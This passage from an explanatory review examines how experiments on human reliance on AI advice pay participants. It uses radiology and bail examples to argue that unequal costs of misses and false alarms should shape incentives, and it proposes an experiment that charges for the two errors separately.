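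Regulators' files contain little evidence on how people respond to the output. In *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025) examined the documents for 717 radiology devices authorised in the United States. Only 56 (8%) had been tested with a human user.

In *Is a score enough?* (2025), Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues propose reporting each score with two error rates calculated from the hospital's own past cases. In their example, 98% of mammograms scoring 0.2 or higher show no cancer, while 0.24% of those scoring below 0.2 do. A radiologist can work out from these figures that following the cut-off makes sense if a miss is between 49 and about 416 times as bad as a false alarm. But the 98% is an average that includes patients with much higher scores, so a patient who scores exactly 0.2 probably has less than a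 2% chance of cancer. A calibrated probability for each patient would avoid this problem. Bernstein and colleagues expect the error rates to reduce false alarms in particular, and suggest testing this by having radiologists read the same images with and without the rates.

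## How experiments pay participants, and what equal rewards leave out

An experiment on how people use an AI's output has to give them a reason to care about errors, usually money. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviews the payment schemes in 97 studies of decisions made with AI, all of which recruited crowdworkers (people who do short paid tasks online). The search for papers ended in November 2023, so payment practices may have changed since.

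Of the 97 papers, 88 described some part of the pay, and 47 of these combined base pay with a bonus. Kaur and colleagues say the other 41 gave base pay alone, but their other totals (83 papers with base pay, 52 with a bonus, 5 with only a bonus) imply 36. The 41 probably includes the five papers that paid only a bonus. By either count, participants in about two in five of the 97 papers earned the same however well they decided.

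Researchers mostly set payment amounts by rule of thumb. Performance bonuses usually depended on accuracy. One study paid $0.05 for each correctly labelled review, and another paid $5 to anyone who got more than 65% right. Some studies used penalties, such as a gain of 5 cents for a right answer and a loss of 2 cents for a wrong one. Kaur and colleagues don't say how many studies used penalties, and they describe none that charged more for a miss than for a false alarm. Lacson's experiment, a search for weapons and fruit, did charge more for a miss, but it didn't involve an AI.

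Only 12 papers discussed how the pay might have affected the results. The few that varied it disagreed, like the later experiments on stakes.

Kaur and colleagues recommend that researchers take five steps: decide what the payment is for, set a fair base rate, design any bonus, ask participants what they thought of the pay, and consider whether it had side effects. Designing a bonus means choosing an amount, a type, a measure of performance and a rule for turning performance into money. The cost ratio belongs in the measure or the rule, but none of the steps includes it, so a researcher could follow all five and still reward overall accuracy.

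Participants also need to know how researchers will score their decisions. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can call a decision biased only if the participant had enough information to work out the best one. They examined 39 studies that claimed to find flawed decisions with AI, and only 10 met this standard in at least one condition. When the scoring is unclear, one participant may treat a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm while another treats the two as equal. Both may decide sensibly, but the researchers will call at least one of them biased.

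### Ninety per cent accurate, with no tumours found

Suppose two people read the same 100 scans, 10 of which show a tumour. Reader A reports no tumours. Reader B finds nine of the tumours but raises 18 false alarms.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 10 | 1 |
| False alarms | 0 | 18 |
| Correct answers | 90 | 81 |
| Pay at $0.10 per correct answer | $9.00 | $8.10 |
| Harm at a cost ratio of 10 | 100 | 28 |

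Reader A earns more, but Reader B does less harm if a miss is more than twice as bad as a false alarm. Both would get the full bonus under the scheme that paid $5 for accuracy above 65%.

Suppose B's answers come from an AI and are shown to a participant who knows nothing else about the scans. Only 9 of the 27 flags are right. With equal pay for every correct answer, the participant should overrule them all and answer as A does. Relative self-reliance is then 100%, because the participant rejects all 18 wrong flags, and relative AI reliance is zero. A researcher might conclude that people distrust AI, when the participant has only earned as much as possible. At a cost ratio of 10, the action threshold is 9.1%, so the same participant should follow every flag.

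### Judge or algorithm?

The choice between a person and an algorithm can depend on the cost ratio in real decisions too. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge could release each defendant on a signature or demand cash bail. In about half the cases, chosen at random, the judge saw a recommendation based on a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment. A recommendation of cash bail corresponds to a flag, and one of release to an all-clear. A miss means releasing someone who then commits a crime or fails to appear in court, and a false alarm means demanding cash bail from someone who would have done neither.

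Seeing the recommendation made the judge somewhat more likely to agree with it. The judge demanded cash bail in 52% of the cases where the algorithm recommended it, compared with 43% when the recommendation was hidden. For recommended releases, agreement rose from 85% to 89%. The overall rate of cash bail hardly changed, and the judge's decisions did not become detectably more accurate.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the algorithm alone with the judge alone. Nobody can observe how a defendant who received cash bail would have behaved if released on a signature, so they could calculate only a range for the difference. For violent crime, the judge was the better choice if a miss was at most about 2.9 times as bad as needless bail. For failure to appear, the limit was about 0.61 times. (The paper gives the inverse ratios, 0.35 and 1.63.) Above these limits, the data don't show which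 was better, and the algorithm was not clearly better at any ratio they tested, up to a miss being 100 times as bad as needless bail.

The trial therefore lets someone who weighs the two errors equally conclude that the judge is better at anticipating violent crime, but it supports no conclusion for someone who considers a violent crime ten times as bad as needless bail.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the cases to Llama 3, by now an old language model. It chose needless bail more often than the judge did. The prompt included instructions to consider both unnecessary incarceration and the risks of release, but no cost ratio. The higher rate of needless bail could reflect poor predictions or a different weighting of the costs, and the comparison can't distinguish between them.

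### When effort costs more than an error

Low pay can cause overreliance even in someone who knows exactly how good the AI is. Joshua Holstein and colleagues show this with a model in *When Thinking Pays Off*. A person can accept the AI's answer or work out their own, which takes effort worth e. A right answer earns a reward γ and a wrong one costs a penalty β. If the AI is right with probability P_AI and the person with probability P_H, the average payoffs are

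accept: P_AI · γ − (1 − P_AI) · β

solve: P_H · γ − (1 − P_H) · β − e.

Accepting is at least as good when

P_AI ≥ P_H − e / (γ + β).

Suppose that a person would be right 90% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time. The person's effort is worth 2 cents and the reward for a right answer is 6 cents. With a penalty of 1 cent for a wrong answer, the effort divided by the sum of the reward and the penalty is 0.02/0.07, or 0.29, so the person should accept advice from any AI that is right at least 61% of the time. With a penalty of 50 cents, that ratio falls to 0.036 and the AI would have to be right at least 86% of the time, so the person should do the work instead. Doing the work becomes the better choice when the penalty rises above 14 cents.

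At the 1-cent penalty, solving the problem would raise the participant's average pay by 0.7 cents but take effort they value at 2 cents, so accepting the worse answer is sensible for them. A researcher who observes this overreliance learns little about what the same person would do when an error could kill a patient.

Only the sum of the reward and the penalty matters in the model, so loss framing has no effect. Adding loss aversion could change the result in either direction. If the loss-aversion coefficient λ multiplies only the penalty, it acts like a larger penalty and reduces overreliance. If effort also feels like a loss, the last term becomes λe / (γ + λβ), which is larger than before, and people accept more advice.

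The model also applies the same penalty to every kind of error. In the example of the 100 scans, suppose that a check takes 2 cents' worth of effort and always reveals the truth, and that every error costs 10 cents. Checking a flag saves 3.3 cents in penalties on average, even compared with ignoring it. Checking an all-clear saves only 0.14 cents, because just 1 of the 73 is wrong, so participants do best by checking the flags and accepting the all-clears. Checking an all-clear becomes worthwhile only when a miss costs more than $1.46, so small, equal penalties give people very little reason to look for the tumours the AI missed.

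Holstein and colleagues tested a different remedy, a bonus for solving problems without the AI. They gave 180 people five minutes to identify objects in up to 30 distorted pictures. Participants in all three groups could each earn at most £1.80 on top of a fixed fee.

| Pay for a correct answer | Accepted the AI's answer outright | Accuracy | Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
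| £0.06 | 51% | 64.3% | 17% |
| £0.03, plus £0.03 for solving it alone | 13% | 63.2% | 45% |
| £0.03, plus £0.06 for solving it alone when the AI's confidence was low | 20% | 65.3% | 32% |

The bonuses greatly reduced reliance but hardly affected accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report both changes in accuracy as statistically significant, but a difference of one percentage point between groups of 60 people, each giving about 25 answers, could easily be due to chance. The targeted bonus looked more useful on pictures that people usually identified better than the AI, where accuracy rose from 50% to 57%, but this gain is uncertain too.

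Some participants admitted choosing to solve a picture and then entering the AI's answer to collect the bonus. The last column overstates how often this happened, since anyone who honestly finds the right answer will match the AI whenever it is right. Still, with the flat bonus, reliance fell by three quarters without any gain in accuracy. This result illustrates a warning from Kaur and colleagues against paying for appropriate reliance in a study meant to measure it.

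Nobody in the experiment lost money for a wrong answer, so it did not test the model's prediction about the effect of a large penalty. The task had 16 possible answers and no equivalent of a miss or a false alarm.

### From crowdworkers to radiologists

The unequal consequences of errors are only one difference between a typical experiment and a hospital. The table shows how each difference probably distorts an experiment's results.

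| Difference | Typical experiment | Radiology | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost ratio | 1 | Above 1 | People follow too few flags and too many all-clears |
| Kind of loss | Cents, or a story | Injury or death | Too little loss aversion |
| Who suffers | The participant | The patient | Unknown |
| Prevalence | Often 50% | Much lower, below 1% in screening | Too few misses |
| Expertise | Little | Years of training | Too much reliance |
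| Feedback | Prompt, or none | Late and incomplete | Depends on which errors come to light |
| Accountability | Almost none | Colleagues and courts | Too little agreement with flags |

The cost ratio and the prevalence can partly offset each other. At a prevalence of 50% and a cost ratio of 1, a reader should act on any evidence that favours disease over health. The same rule is right for screening at a prevalence of 0.5% and a cost ratio of 199. An experiment with equal pay and far too many tumours may therefore happen to require about the right amount of evidence, though it won't reproduce people's tendency to overlook rare targets. Correcting only the prevalence could move the required evidence further from the right amount. With equal pay and a prevalence of 0.5%, participants should demand evidence 199 times as strong, and many would earn the most by calling every case healthy.

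The students' response to a cancer description suggests that a frightening story can make people more cautious without any change in pay. But the researcher doesn't learn what cost ratio the participants have in mind. It is also unclear how people's behaviour changes when someone else bears the loss. They may take more care over a stranger's life than over ten cents of their own, but a radiologist on a fixed salary loses no pay for missing a tumour.

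In Holstein's model, a radiologist should accept less advice than a crowdworker, because training raises P_H and probably lowers e. The table therefore lists too much reliance as the likely distortion. It is only a tendency, since even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions in the mammography experiments.

Feedback differs between professions. Radiologists learn about their false alarms sooner than their misses, so they see more evidence against flags. A judge can find out that a released defendant committed a crime, but not whether a jailed defendant would have, so judges see more evidence against all-clears. A participant who learns the truth after every case sees both kinds of error and may learn to use the AI better than either professional could.

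Anonymous participants also don't have to fear being sued. The mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who overruled a correct flag, so radiologists, unlike crowdworkers, have a legal reason to follow flags.

### Reweighting the results afterwards

There is a reasonable case for equal rewards. If both errors reduce pay by the same amount, participants' choices should reflect what they believe about the AI rather than how bad they privately consider a miss. The researchers can then report misses and false alarms separately, and each hospital can weight them by how serious it considers each error.

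Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, score decisions by their payoff under a stated rule and compare that payoff with what an ideal decision-maker would get with the same information. Part of the shortfall is reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The rest is discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

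Suppose a participant would clear all 100 patients without the AI, but with it follows 18 of its 27 flags, including 5 of the 9 correct ones. Suppose also that the scans contain enough information to tell the correct flags from the wrong ones.

| Decisions | Misses | False alarms | Harm at a ratio of 1 | Harm at a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's | 5 | 13 | 18 | 63 |
| Best choice of 18 flags | 1 | 9 | 10 | 19 |
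| Best choice of any number of flags | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The reliance loss, the difference between the last two rows, is 9 at either ratio. The discrimination loss, the difference between the first two rows, rises from 8 to 44. At a ratio of 10, helping this participant recognise correct flags is therefore much more important than discouraging them from following so many.

The distinction also changed the interpretation of an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues. They had suspected that explanations of an AI's answers to law school admission questions made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this did little harm. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

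Reweighting gives the right total for decisions people have already made, but it doesn't show what they would have done if the costs had been different. In the 100-scan example, a sensible participant under equal rewards overrules every flag, and reweighting those decisions at a ratio of 10 gives a harm of 100. If the experimenter had charged ten times as much for a miss, the same participant would have followed every flag and caused a harm of 28, so 72 of the 100 units come from the pay scheme.

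Asking for probabilities avoids this problem. If the participant reports a 33% chance of a tumour after a flag and 1.4% after an all-clear, a researcher can apply any threshold later. Hullman and colleagues say researchers should normally use the same rule to pay participants and to evaluate them, but they allow an exception for probabilities reported under a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest reports. The squared-error bonus in Agarwal's radiology experiment is an example of such a rule.

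Even honestly reported probabilities may not predict people's decisions. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked people for the probability that a defendant would be rearrested and for a yes-or-no prediction. No fixed threshold connected the two answers, and people did better at giving probabilities than at making the prediction. People may therefore decide differently from how they should according to a 9.1% threshold applied to their stated probabilities.

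Pay can also affect what people try to learn. Under squared error, reporting r when the true probability is p raises the average loss by (r − p)². Reporting 0% instead of 2% therefore adds 0.0004, while reporting 30% instead of 50% adds 0.04, a hundred times as much. Yet at a cost ratio of 99, the first mistake leads to sending home a patient who should be recalled, while the second doesn't change the decision. Participants paid this way have almost no incentive to distinguish a 2% risk from no risk, and if they never learn to do so, reweighting can't make up for it. Lacson's participants also became worse at telling targets from clutter when the experimenters described the large payment as a penalty, so the description of the pay may affect how well people see as well as how they decide.

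### An experiment with unequal charges

A better experiment would charge participants separately for misses and false alarms from the start. It could use the numbers from the 100-scan example, in which 10 patients have the disease and the AI finds nine of them and raises 18 false alarms. A prevalence of 10% is close to the rate of clots in the hospitals that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, so the task could be realistic without requiring thousands of scans per person. Participants would know the prevalence, the AI's error rates and the charges, and would have to pass a short test on them before starting.

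Everyone would begin with $40. Half would lose $0.28 for any error, while the others would lose $1.90 for a miss and $0.19 for a false alarm. Someone who always followed the AI would lose $5.32 under either scheme, so the stakes would be similar even though a miss costs the same as a false alarm in the first scheme and ten times as much in the second. The most anyone could lose is $36.10, so the $40 would always cover the charges. Half of the participants under each scheme would work without the AI, to show how the charges affect their own reading of the scans.

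The table shows how far a participant's own reading must change the odds of disease to justify overruling the AI.

| AI's output | Cost ratio of 1 | Cost ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Overrule unless the reading at least doubles the odds | Overrule only if the reading cuts the odds to a fifth or less |
| All-clear | Overrule only if the reading raises the odds at least 72-fold | Overrule only if the reading raises the odds at least 7.2-fold |

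Participants who respond to the cost ratio should follow more flags and fewer all-clears when misses cost more. A single reliance score could hide this response, because the two changes partly cancel out. Researchers should separately report how often participants follow correct flags, wrong flags, correct all-clears and wrong all-clears.

To test loss framing separately, additional groups could get the same final pay described as earnings. The loss-aversion coefficient λ cancels when both errors are losses, so any difference in results between the two descriptions would have to come from something else, such as closer attention.

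The experiment would be expensive because each participant would see only one wrong all-clear. If participants catch about half of the tumours the AI misses, an experiment with 100 people per group could reliably detect only changes of about 20 percentage points or more. Detecting a 10-point change would take about 400 people per group, or roughly $55,000 in payments for the four main groups.

The researchers should then repeat the experiment with radiologists and real past scans. The bonus made no detectable difference in Agarwal's experiment, so money may have little effect on radiologists. For that reason, the instructions should also express the cost ratio as harm to patients, and a senior colleague could review the decisions of a random half of the radiologists. Crowdworkers and radiologists will probably differ in how often they follow the AI, but it would be more useful to compare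 how much each group's behavior changes when the cost ratio rises from 1 to 10. If the changes are similar, researchers could use cheap online experiments to predict how radiologists would respond to other cost ratios.
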